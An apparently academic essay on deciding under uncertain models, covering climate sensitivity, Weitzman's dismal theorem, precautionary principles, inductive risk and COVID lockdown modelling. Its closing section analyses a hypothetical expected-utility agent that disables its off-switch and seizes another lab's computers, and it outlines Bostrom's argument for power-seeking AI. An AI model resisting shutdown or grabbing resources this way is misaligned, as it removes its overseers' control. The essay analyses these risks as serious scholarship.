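Even symmetric uncertainty about a calculation's inputs can produce lopsided uncertainty about the result. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, included a small chance of very high values.

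With no feedbacks, a doubling would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, the total is

1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² + … = 1.2/(1 − f).

In climate models, f typically averaged about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The middle column of the table shows the warming for values of f spaced one standard deviation apart. The right-hand column shows the warming with a correction that Roe and Baker's critics thought essential.

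| Feedback, f | Warming by the formula (°C) | Warming with a squared term (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.52 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.78 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.91 | 13.3 | 6.0 |

Evenly spaced values of f give unevenly spaced temperatures. Moving two steps down from the middle reduces the warming by 1.5°C, while moving two steps up increases it by 9.9°C, because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero as f approaches 1.

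Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, called this a mathematical error. The formula treats the relation between radiation and temperature as a straight line, although in reality it curves. To allow for the curve, they kept a term in the square of the warming, so that the equation becomes

(1 − f)T + bT² = 1.2.

When f is close to 1, the first term is nearly zero, so the warming depends mostly on the squared term, which the simple formula omits. If b is positive, the warming at f = 1 is √(1.2/b), which is finite. Zaliapin and Ghil concluded that a small disturbance can have a very large effect only when the climate is at or near a tipping point.

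They were right about the mathematics near f = 1, but how much the correction matters for the real climate depends on the size of the squared term. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, estimated that term from a range of published studies. The right-hand column uses the largest value they found, which corresponds to a b of about 0.018. The most extreme figure falls from 13.3 to 6.0°C, but 6.0 is still 3 degrees above the middle value, while the lowest figure is only about 1 degree below it. They estimated that the squared term would have to be 20 times as large to make the distribution symmetrical.

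Roe and Armour also found a long upper tail by a method that doesn't use climate models, so the tail wasn't simply a product of one flawed formula. They divided past warming by the net heating that caused it. The warming was fairly well known, but the heating wasn't, because nobody was sure how far pollution had offset the effect of greenhouse gases. Their central figures imply a sensitivity of about 3.1°C. The sensitivity would be 8.0°C if the heating were one standard deviation lower and 1.9°C if it were one standard deviation higher.

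Long tails can shrink as knowledge improves. Roe and Baker were pessimistic about this, but Hannart and two colleagues (2009) argued that even on Roe and Baker's assumptions, a smaller spread in the feedbacks would reduce the uncertainty about warming almost proportionally. Roe and Armour expected progress to come mainly from combining several kinds of evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had done this by 2021, and judged the sensitivity very likely to be between 2 and 5°C.

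### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman made the most extreme claim about what uncertainty implies. According to his *dismal theorem*, presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

The theorem concerns *fat-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off more slowly than exponentially. The bell curve, by contrast, has thin tails. Weitzman's argument depends on certain conditions.

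1. As people become poorer, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and there is only a finite amount of data from which to estimate it.
3. Before looking at the data, people don't rule out any spread, however large.
4. Nothing else limits how far consumption could fall.

If people knew the spread exactly, they could use a bell curve, and the expected loss would be finite. Because they don't, they have to average over every spread consistent with the data, including some very large ones, and this turns the bell curve into a distribution with fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin enough to keep the expected loss finite. People would then be willing to give up any amount of consumption today to be sure of one more unit in the future.

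In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus showed that whether a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite depends on how quickly losses grow compared with how quickly their probabilities fall. His simplified model uses one number for how fat the tail is and another for how much people dislike extreme poverty. With one pair of values, each successive halving of consumption is about a quarter as likely as the one before, but the loss of welfare is 5.7 times as great. Each halving therefore adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the sum is infinite. With another pair, each halving is less than a fifth as likely as the one before, and the loss is only 2.8 times as great. Each halving then adds half as much as the last, so the sum is finite even though the tail is still fat.

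Nordhaus considers the first condition unrealistic. Suppose people could deflect an asteroid for 10 trillion dollars. If total ruin is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million, but no society behaves like this. He prefers to treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad.

He also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. The expected loss from asteroids might be infinite, but if nothing could stop the very worst ones, they wouldn't affect any decision. For climate change, he thinks that evidence about past climates puts an upper limit on sensitivity, and that the record of past collapses in consumption doesn't have a fat enough tail. Nordhaus (2009) had already concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem's conditions don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations.

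Weitzman didn't believe society should spend everything on preventing one disaster. He avoided an infinite answer by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to choose. In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

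Nordhaus still accepts a weaker claim, that unlikely extremes sometimes make up a large part of the expected loss. He compares this to writing a building code for earthquakes. An engineer might begin with earthquakes that have at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, then include rarer ones and see whether the rules change. The rarest earthquakes can be ignored if the rules soon stop changing. But if the rules keep changing, excluding rare cases because the figures are unreliable may leave out most of the problem.

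### Distrust as a reason for caution

Some writers argue that distrusting climate models is a reason to worry more about the climate. Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) ask in *Climate models and precautionary measures*, "what would the correct policy be if we had no reliable models?"

1. Humanity has only one planet, so even a small chance of irreversible harm to it is unacceptable.
2. Large emissions of carbon dioxide take the climate beyond the conditions for which we have any record.
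3. In a poorly understood system, harm increases faster than the size of the disturbance.
4. The less reliable the models are, the less able anyone is to rule out irreversible harm.
5. Therefore distrust of the models strengthens the case for reducing emissions.

Doubt about a model can lower the estimate of one risk and raise the estimate of another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a climate model puts the chance of severe but recoverable damage at 60 per cent and the chance of irreversible ruin at 0.1 per cent. A sceptic gives the model an even chance of being adequate, and thinks that if it isn't, the chances are 20 per cent and 1 per cent. Averaging the two sets of figures gives him a 40 per cent chance of severe damage, a third lower than the model's estimate, and a 0.55 per cent chance of ruin, more than five times the model's estimate. His doubt therefore increases the expected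 harm if ruin is more than about 44 times as bad as severe damage, and reduces it otherwise.

The argument therefore depends on whether ruin is a serious possibility and how much worse it is than ordinary damage. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat ruin as infinitely bad because its effects last for ever. They also argue that repeatedly taking a small chance of ruin makes it practically certain in the end. For example, someone who takes a one in ten thousand chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined.

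Repeating a risk raises the total chance of ruin, but doesn't always make ruin inevitable. If society learned enough each time to halve the risk, the total over an unlimited number of attempts would never exceed two in ten thousand. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also creates a problem that the dismal theorem shares. If reducing emissions has any chance of causing ruin, for instance through a war over scarce energy, then both courses have an infinite expected loss and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, people have to compare the probabilities, which requires knowing something about how each disaster could happen.

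Judith Curry, a climate scientist who doubts that models can project future harm reliably, denies that warming threatens ruin. She argues that its effects differ between regions, some of which may benefit, and that drastic cuts in emissions may do more harm than the warming. She accepts that urgent global cuts would be justified if humanity did face ruin. She also reads the Intergovernmental Panel's 2014 assessment as finding no threat to human existence this century. But that assessment rests partly on models, so people who distrust models can't fully rely on it to rule out the worst outcomes. They need evidence that doesn't depend on models, such as how the climate responded to past changes in carbon dioxide.

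### Without a model, why this hazard?

The hardest objection for Norman and colleagues is that someone with no model has no reason to worry about carbon dioxide in particular. People change the world in many ways, and nobody can rule out that one of the others will be ruinous. A rapid move away from fossil fuels would also put an economy of billions of people into unprecedented conditions.

Norman and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that the burden of proof moves to those who deny the harm only after someone has shown that the human effect is large enough to matter. But showing this requires knowing that carbon dioxide is accumulating and that it traps heat, which is itself a model, though a much simpler one than the detailed simulations that sceptics usually attack. The argument works well against someone who accepts the basic physics and doubts the simulations, but it fails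 against someone who doubts the basic physics too, because he has been given no reason to single out carbon dioxide from everything else people release.

For genetically modified crops, the simple model is missing or disputed. Taleb and colleagues apply the same general reasoning to these crops and recommend severe limits on them, although they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. The statistician Andrew Gelman is sympathetic to the idea that risks to everyone at once need special treatment, but wary of arguments about the burden of proof. Taleb and colleagues treat the crops' possible benefits as limited, but one reader of Gelman's blog suggested these might be very large or even infinite.

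Several other readers objected that the paper gave no credible route from the crops to a global catastrophe. Taleb and his co-authors use the term "carpenter fallacy" for the belief that a gambler must understand carpentry to understand the risks of roulette. One reader answered that knowing how a wheel is built helps show whether it is fair. Similarly, knowing how a hazard works seems useful for deciding whether it deserves caution, because the general mathematics of ruin applies equally to every hazard that could cause it.

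When a simple model already identifies a hazard, distrust of the detailed models can strengthen the case for caution. The basic calculation, which leaves out feedbacks, gives 1.2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The detailed models are one of the main reasons for thinking that feedbacks won't add another 10 degrees. Someone who accepts the basic calculation but rejects the detailed models therefore loses some of the evidence against an even worse outcome, as well as some of the evidence for severe damage.

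### The record of failed predictions

The other main objection appeals to experience. A 2007 post on Econlib, an economics website, discusses the claim that scepticism about climate models should increase concern about both unexpectedly mild and unexpectedly severe warming. Its author replies that people should be extremely sceptical of every prediction of severe disaster, because such predictions are almost always wrong. He concedes that strong enough evidence could outweigh this scepticism.

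Failed predictions are easy to find. Londoners expected pestilence from the stinking Thames in 1858, and Carl Sagan warned in 1991 that smoke from Kuwait's oil fires might damage harvests in Asia. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But Econlib doesn't give a count of how many predictions came true and how many failed, and the result would depend on which predictions were included. A count that included every prophecy of the end of the world would show a much lower success rate than one limited to engineers' warnings about particular dams.

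In the formula from "Probing the Improbable", a poor record of past warnings can lower the chance that a new warning's model is adequate, and it can also suggest a figure for the risk if the model is inadequate. Suppose that 2 per cent of comparable warnings had come true. A reader who knew nothing else about a new one might put its risk at 2 per cent, far below what the person issuing it claimed. But a 2 per cent chance that a city will be destroyed would still be alarming, even though such warnings were almost always wrong.

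The record of past warnings can also understate the danger, because people sometimes prevent the disasters they are warned about. Suppose 10 out of 100 warnings are correct, and people act in time to prevent eight of the disasters. A historian would find two disasters and 98 apparent false alarms, although ignoring a warning would have carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed to restrict these gases in 1987, so no one found out how much damage unrestricted use would have done.

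One reader of the Econlib post raised a version of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument. Predictions of human extinction have all failed so far, but nobody would be around to record one that came true. The record is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller disasters such as famines, which leave survivors who can count both the predictions that failed and those that came true.

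Even an accurate count of false alarms wouldn't show how much attention a warning deserves. Nearly all of the landslide model's warnings were false, but they were still useful because the model warned more often about dangerous hillsides than about harmless ones. To find out whether predictions of disaster are useful in the same way, someone would also have to count the disasters that nobody predicted and the quiet periods when nobody raised an alarm. The record of the same model, or the same kind of model, is a much better guide to a particular warning than the record of everyone who has ever predicted a catastrophe.

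## When a doubtful model is reason enough to act

Someone who has estimated the probability of a danger, allowing for doubts about the model, still has to decide what to do. A 3 per cent chance of a landslide may justify clearing a drain but not demolishing a house. The decision depends on costs as well as evidence, so people who agree about how good a model is can reasonably disagree about whether to act on it.

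### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the loss has a probability of p, the precaution saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

Meteorologists use this *cost-loss rule* to work out what a forecast is worth to different users. If L is 50, the threshold is 2 per cent when C is 1 and 10 per cent when C is 5.

A warning from the crude landslide model raised the estimated risk for a hillside from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent. That is enough to justify a precaution that costs 1, such as clearing drains, but not one that costs 5, such as building a wall. The table gives the total cost of precautions, landslides and geologist's visits, at 0.2 per visit, for the same 10,000 hillsides.

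| Policy | Total if the precaution costs 1 | Total if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Protect every hillside | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Protect after a warning | 3,560 | 15,800 |
| Send the geologist after a warning, protect if she finds signs of instability | 1,792 | 2,712 |

Clearing drains after every warning saves 1,440 compared with doing nothing, even though 97 per cent of the warnings are false alarms. Building a wall after every warning costs three times as much as ignoring the model. But people who can only build walls can still use the model to decide where to send the geologist.

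The rule doesn't require an exact probability. If the threshold is 2 per cent, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent should both act. Crude models are therefore most useful when the threshold is far from any plausible estimate of the risk.

But the rule assumes that the precaution always works and does no harm. It also assumes that people can measure C and L in the same units and that only the average result matters. Someone who would be ruined by a landslide might sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid one, as people do when they buy insurance. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the cost. When the police close a street because of a loose brick, shopkeepers lose business to keep pedestrians safe.

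### Precautions that are risky or permanent

If a precaution prevents only a share e of the loss, and does harm of its own that averages H, the rule becomes

p > (C + H)/(eL).

If C is 1 and L is 50, halving the precaution's chance of working raises the threshold from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. If the precaution also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50, H is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 6 per cent, so the landslide warning would no longer be enough to justify acting.

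In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that experts thought was related to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, or about one for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticized officials for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as a single decision. Stockpiling the vaccine would have cost money but injured nobody, and officials could have waited to see whether the virus spread. The argument for vaccinating at once was that flu might spread faster than health workers could give injections.

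Waiting is valuable when a precaution is permanent and better information is coming. Suppose a family believes the hillside above them has a 20 per cent chance of being unstable, in which case it will eventually slide. Moving away for good would cost 5, and a slide would cost 50. Under the cost-loss rule they should move, because 20 per cent is above the threshold of 10 per cent. But if a survey next week will show whether the hillside is unstable, they can wait and move only if it is, which costs 1 on average instead of 5. The hillside might slide before the survey, but waiting still costs less on average unless nearly half of unstable hillsides slide within the week.

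If the harm is permanent and about to happen, the same reasoning favours acting early. A family can go home after a week in a hotel, but it may not be able to recover from the harm of staying.

### Whether to publish a warning

A modeller with a crude result also has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing a false warning can cause needless expense, and withholding a true one can lead to deaths. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid this risk.

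1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner pointed out that we want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the builders of the atomic bomb had insisted on being that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. If he is right, the landslide modeller should need less evidence to call a hillside dangerous when it is above a school than when it is above an empty field.

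Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the scientist who tests it can't know every use people will make of the result. On this view, the modeller should publish the 2.9 per cent figure. A village whose threshold is 2 per cent will then clear its drains, while a railway company whose threshold is 10 per cent will keep its trains running.

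Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey denied this, because having a degree of confidence in something isn't the same as accepting a claim about that degree of confidence.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's position in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions scientists make before they have a probability to report. One case is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while excluding them risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

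The landslide modeller faces similar choices. Suppose that 50 of the 2,970 hillsides with a false warning did move slightly. If she counts them as slides, the risk after a warning is 4.6 per cent instead of 2.9. A town whose threshold is 4 per cent would act on the higher figure but not the lower, so her choice of what to count as a slide may determine whether the town acts.

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a Dutch institute's estimate that, if overhead power lines cause childhood leukaemia, they account for 0.4 to 0.5 of the roughly 110 cases a year in the Netherlands. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, many not stated in the institute's report. They considered the most influential assumption to be that the lines cause the disease at all. Some of the most doubtful assumptions were in numbers the modellers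 had taken from other fields.

In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't take the place of evidence, so scientists may not simply believe whatever would have the best effects. The modeller may count the doubtful hillsides because missing a real slide would be worse than raising a false alarm, but not because she has always wanted the village to move.

Gregor Betz defends Jeffrey's side by arguing that scientists can hedge. The modeller can publish both 2.9 and 4.6 per cent, explain the difference, and let the town decide. This seems the best policy where it is practical, but nobody can report the effect of every small choice in a large model. Douglas's argument still applies to the choices the modeller leaves out.

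### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, contains the best-known attempt to justify publishing a warning from a crude model. They had built World3, a computer model of the world's population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they ran it assuming no major change in policy, the simulated population and industry grew for several decades and then collapsed before 2100.

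*The Limits to Growth* called its model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" and gave two reasons for publishing it anyway. First, governments were making decisions every day that would affect the world for decades. Those decisions would rest on some model in any case, even if it was only the one in a politician's head, so they couldn't wait for a perfect one. Second, growth followed by collapse was such a basic pattern that improvements to the model were unlikely to remove it.

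By the book's figures, known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 per cent a year. With the same growth, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years. So even if the reserves had been underestimated fivefold, the shortage would have come only about 60 years later.

*Models of Doom* (1973), the leading criticism, came from a group at the University of Sussex. It argued that World3 allowed industry to grow exponentially but not the technology that might sustain it. When the group assumed that people would get one or two per cent better each year at finding and recycling resources and at controlling pollution, the model's collapse came much later or not at all.

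If industry found ways to do the same work with 2 per cent less chromium every year, chromium use would grow by only about 0.6 per cent a year and the original reserves would last about 210 years. The original result was robust to parameter errors, such as a wrong figure for the reserves, but not to the structural error of leaving out continual improvement.

Nobody knows whether such improvements can continue for a century, as a defender of the book could point out, so the collapse depended on a question that couldn't be settled with the model. The first reason given for publishing the book is good, since publishing is cheap and the book prompted others to build better models. But the book also recommended that the world stop the growth of its population and industry. This would have been extremely costly, above all for poor countries, so the recommendation needed much better evidence that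 technology couldn't keep up.

### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles can guide decisions when nobody can supply a probability for the cost-loss rule. They vary greatly in how much they demand. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* quotes a well-known version that European ministers adopted at Bergen in 1990. Under this version, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent environmental harm. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify which measures to take. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

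In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal, which causes deadly air pollution. A regulator who delays a new drug until it is certainly safe may let patients die for lack of it. Sunstein thinks these principles seem to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. His objection, like Hansson's symmetry tests for mere possibility arguments, means that people have to consider the dangers on both sides.

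In reply, Read argues that precaution has to cover all the risks together. A person who always stays at home to avoid traffic isn't being careful, because he will suffer from lack of exercise. This is sensible, but it gives up the strong version, since people then have to compare one risk with another.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the precautionary principle to cases where it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He adapts the conditions for identifying these cases from John Rawls's theory of justice.

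- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The worst outcomes of the other options are unacceptable.
- The outcomes that people consider are realistic ones.

These conditions avoid Sunstein's objection because they aren't met when the precaution could itself lead to something unacceptable. They also resemble the cost-loss rule. If people give up little by being careful and could lose almost everything otherwise, C/L is tiny, so they don't need to know the probability precisely. Gardiner's principle is much less helpful when a precaution requires a large sacrifice. It also requires deciding which outcomes are realistic, and Betz and Katzav disagree about how to do that for results from false models.

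Daniel Steel adds a two-part requirement of proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it doesn't also rule it out. It should also be *efficient*, meaning that people should choose a less costly precaution over a more costly one when both are consistent.

The Dutch power lines show how these versions differ. A strong principle would ban the lines until someone proved them safe, but it would also rule out the ban, because hospitals need electricity. Gardiner's version probably doesn't apply, because half a case of leukaemia a year is a small enough risk to weigh against the very high cost of moving the lines. Steel's version supports inexpensive precautions, such as the Dutch government's 2005 advice to local authorities to avoid building new homes close to the lines where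 they reasonably could. That advice was sensible even though nobody had established the main assumption behind the calculation.

### Imperial College's Report 9

In Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nothing was done to control it. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives the report's range for Great Britain as 410,000 to 550,000 deaths without any measures and 5,600 to 48,000 with the most extensive ones.

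The team used CovidSim, a program it had developed to study flu in Southeast Asia. It simulates individual people who meet and infect one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. The researchers compared *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic while immunity builds up, with *suppression*, which cuts contact until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. They projected that under mitigation, demand would exceed the capacity of Britain's hospitals several times over, and they recommended suppression.

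According to Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020), the British and American governments quickly changed their strategies. Britain closed most schools on 20 March and ordered people to stay at home, with few exceptions, on 23 March. White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, point out that ministers also had other evidence. The ministers' scientific advisers estimated that Britain was two to four weeks behind Italy, where the health system was close to collapse.

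The largest figure in the report didn't depend on the details of the simulation. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

1 − z = e^(−Rz),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. The team's main assumption was that R was 2.4, which makes z about 88 per cent. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and the team assumed that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die, which gives about 515,000 deaths. But this agreement is no evidence about what would really have happened, because both calculations assume that people don't become more careful as others around them die.

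### The charge against governments

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) argued that governments didn't have good enough evidence for lockdowns. Winsberg had defended climate projections against the hawkmoth argument, but he and his co-authors judged the epidemic models harshly.

1. The more a government restricts people's freedom, the better the evidence it needs.
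2. Lockdowns restricted freedom severely.
3. The data and models behind them were poor.
4. Therefore governments imposed lockdowns without meeting their duty to justify them.

Brennan and colleagues accept that lockdowns could be justified in theory, and they don't argue that milder policies would have been better.

To support the third premise, they claimed that early estimates of the death rate were too high because they came mostly from people ill enough to need care, that Report 9 overestimated the need for intensive care, and that there was no good evidence that lockdowns worked. They also thought that epidemiologists tend to exaggerate, because a scientist who predicts too few deaths is blamed more than one who predicts too many. This is an accusation about inductive risk, that the modellers' own incentives had determined which mistakes they preferred to make.

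### The reply

van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, checked these claims and rejected them. The critics had cited an early World Health Organization figure of 3.4 per cent for the death rate, but this was the share of reported cases that had died. Report 9 used 0.9 per cent of all infections, which was well within later estimates. There were also some studies of lockdowns' effectiveness by May 2020, when the critics were writing.

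For intensive care, van Basshuysen and White used the projection closest to what Britain did. It showed demand peaking at 4,000 beds, and about 3,900 were occupied in England alone at the April peak. They call this remarkably accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose the projection afterwards from a range of scenarios. A more optimistic scenario, which the critics had reproduced, had a peak of 1,600 beds. The comparison still undermines the charge that the model greatly exaggerated demand. The report's projected death toll under suppression was much too low, since Britain had recorded more than 100,000 deaths by the end of January 2021. But this isn't a clean test of the projection, because the government had relaxed many restrictions the previous summer.

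They also disputed the evidence of bias. Doctors detect the most serious cases of a new disease first, so early estimates of its death rate would be too high even if epidemiologists had no fear of blame. This removes most of the support for the accusation of bias, though it doesn't prove that epidemiologists are unbiased.

The critics replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* that van Basshuysen and White had misread their claims. In *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers*, van Basshuysen and White (2021) answered that they had tried to show only that the critics' argument rested on false premises, not that lockdowns were justified. In Pollock's terms, they had offered an undercutting defeater.

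They also objected to how the critics used the figure of 2.2 million American deaths. The critics had taken 6.7 per cent of it, about 147,000, as the number the model implied for Florida, and compared that with the much lower number of real deaths there. But the 2.2 million was a *projection* of what would happen under stated conditions, one of which was that nobody changed their behaviour, which the report called unlikely.

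The objection is correct, but it also weakens the figure as a justification for a lockdown. In the cost-loss rule, L is the loss that the precaution would prevent. If frightened people would have avoided one another anyway, a compulsory lockdown could prevent only the deaths that would still have occurred. The lockdown's own cost was also smaller, because unemployment and business closures had begun to rise before the official measures, as White and colleagues note. Report 9 didn't estimate either reduction. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, by a critic of lockdowns, quotes the report's statement that "we do not consider the ethical or economic implications".

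### Acting before the evidence is in

White and colleagues do defend the first lockdowns, though only in rich countries that could soften the economic harm. They argue that a government may restrict freedom on uncertain evidence when ordinary behaviour puts other people at unacceptable risk and there is no time to find out more. If infections double every four days, they will grow about elevenfold while a government waits two weeks for better data.

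They also think Report 9 was good enough for a rough conclusion. A study of CovidSim found that changing its most influential settings usually left its projections at the same order of magnitude. Since the projected demand under mitigation was several times hospital capacity, even half that demand would have been too much. This supports the claim that people had to cut their contacts drastically, but it doesn't show that the government had to force them to.

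Their case also depends on the decision being reversible. A government can lift a lockdown that proves too harmful, but it can't undo two weeks of uncontrolled infection. The critics had compared lockdowns with imprisoning a suspect without enough evidence. White and colleagues reply that the first lockdown was more like holding a suspect for 24 hours while the police investigate. The police may do this on weak evidence but need much better evidence to hold him for months.

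This seems the best answer to the charge. It justifies a short lockdown in March 2020, when waiting was dangerous and evidence was scarce, but it makes each extension harder to justify. A government that keeps using emergency standards has to explain why it still doesn't know more. The critics' demand for that explanation holds despite the factual errors that van Basshuysen and White found.

### False alarms and later warnings

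A false alarm can also make people less likely to heed the next warning. If each one does damage worth 0.5 to public trust, a precaution with C at 1 and L at 50 is worth taking when

50p > 1 + 0.5(1 − p),

which raises the threshold from 2 per cent to just under 3. The 2.9 per cent risk after a landslide warning then falls slightly short.

The evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Those areas may differ in other ways, though the researchers tried to allow for this. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes had prompted evacuation orders and then missed the state, and found that the false alarms had little effect on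 whether people left.

The way forecasters express a warning may matter more than how often their warnings prove false. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt the roads on cold nights. Reducing false alarms made them only slightly more willing to follow advice, while giving them the probability of frost improved their decisions more. Someone who was told that the chance of frost was 30 per cent has less reason to feel deceived when there is none.

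People can also remember the top of a range as if it were a prediction. According to van Basshuysen and White, a group including Neil Ferguson, the lead author of Report 9, estimated in 2000 that between 63 and 136,000 people might develop the human form of mad cow disease. Fewer than 200 people died, which was within the range, but critics of Report 9 cited 136,000 as a failed prediction.

An exaggerated warning can also take money from other problems. Saltelli and colleagues repeat an account in which one model attributed 250,000 deaths in South Africa in 1999 to AIDS, although only 375,000 people died there from all causes that year. A later and better model gave 92,000. According to a second-hand claim, malaria research was short of funds because of the expected AIDS disaster.

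The model's death total for South Africa's AIDS epidemic was far too high, but even the lower figure of 92,000 deaths a year was ample reason to provide treatment. President Thabo Mbeki's government instead questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and delayed giving people antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths.

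Much of the damage to trust comes from warning the public before anyone has checked the warning. If the landslide warnings go to the geologist first, most of the false alarms will take up an afternoon of her time and never reach the public.

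## Idealised agents and the risks of artificial intelligence

Ministers who distrusted the epidemic models in March 2020 could also look at the hospitals in Italy. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have had much less to observe. Some of their best-known arguments begin with an imaginary agent whose choices are perfectly consistent, which nobody has built, and conclude that a very capable AI would seek resources and resist interference. It therefore matters whether that conclusion depends on the agent's choices being perfectly consistent.

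### The expected-utility agent

The imaginary agent comes from decision theory. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, which is higher the better the outcome satisfies the agent's goals. To evaluate an action A, it multiplies the utility U of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it does A, and adds up the results:

U(W₁)P(W₁|A) + U(W₂)P(W₂|A) + …

The sum is the *expected utility* of A, and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The definition doesn't limit what the agent may value.

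Suppose an idealised agent's only goal is to calculate digits of π. If it runs all year it will calculate 1,000 billion of them, but there is a 20 per cent chance that engineers will switch it off halfway through. Its expected total is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500, or 900 billion. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to calculate 10 billion digits, doing so raises its expected total to 990 billion, so it disables the switch. It would also take over a neighbouring laboratory's computers if the extra digits outweighed the digits lost in doing so. The agent doesn't need to fear death or dislike engineers, and the same reasoning would apply if its goal were to make paperclips.

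The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly as follows.

1. An intelligent agent could have almost any goal.
2. For most goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goals and gains resources.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore usually pursue these things.
4. People need many of the same resources, and may try to switch the agent off or change its goals.
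5. Therefore an agent far more capable than people would probably come into conflict with them and win.

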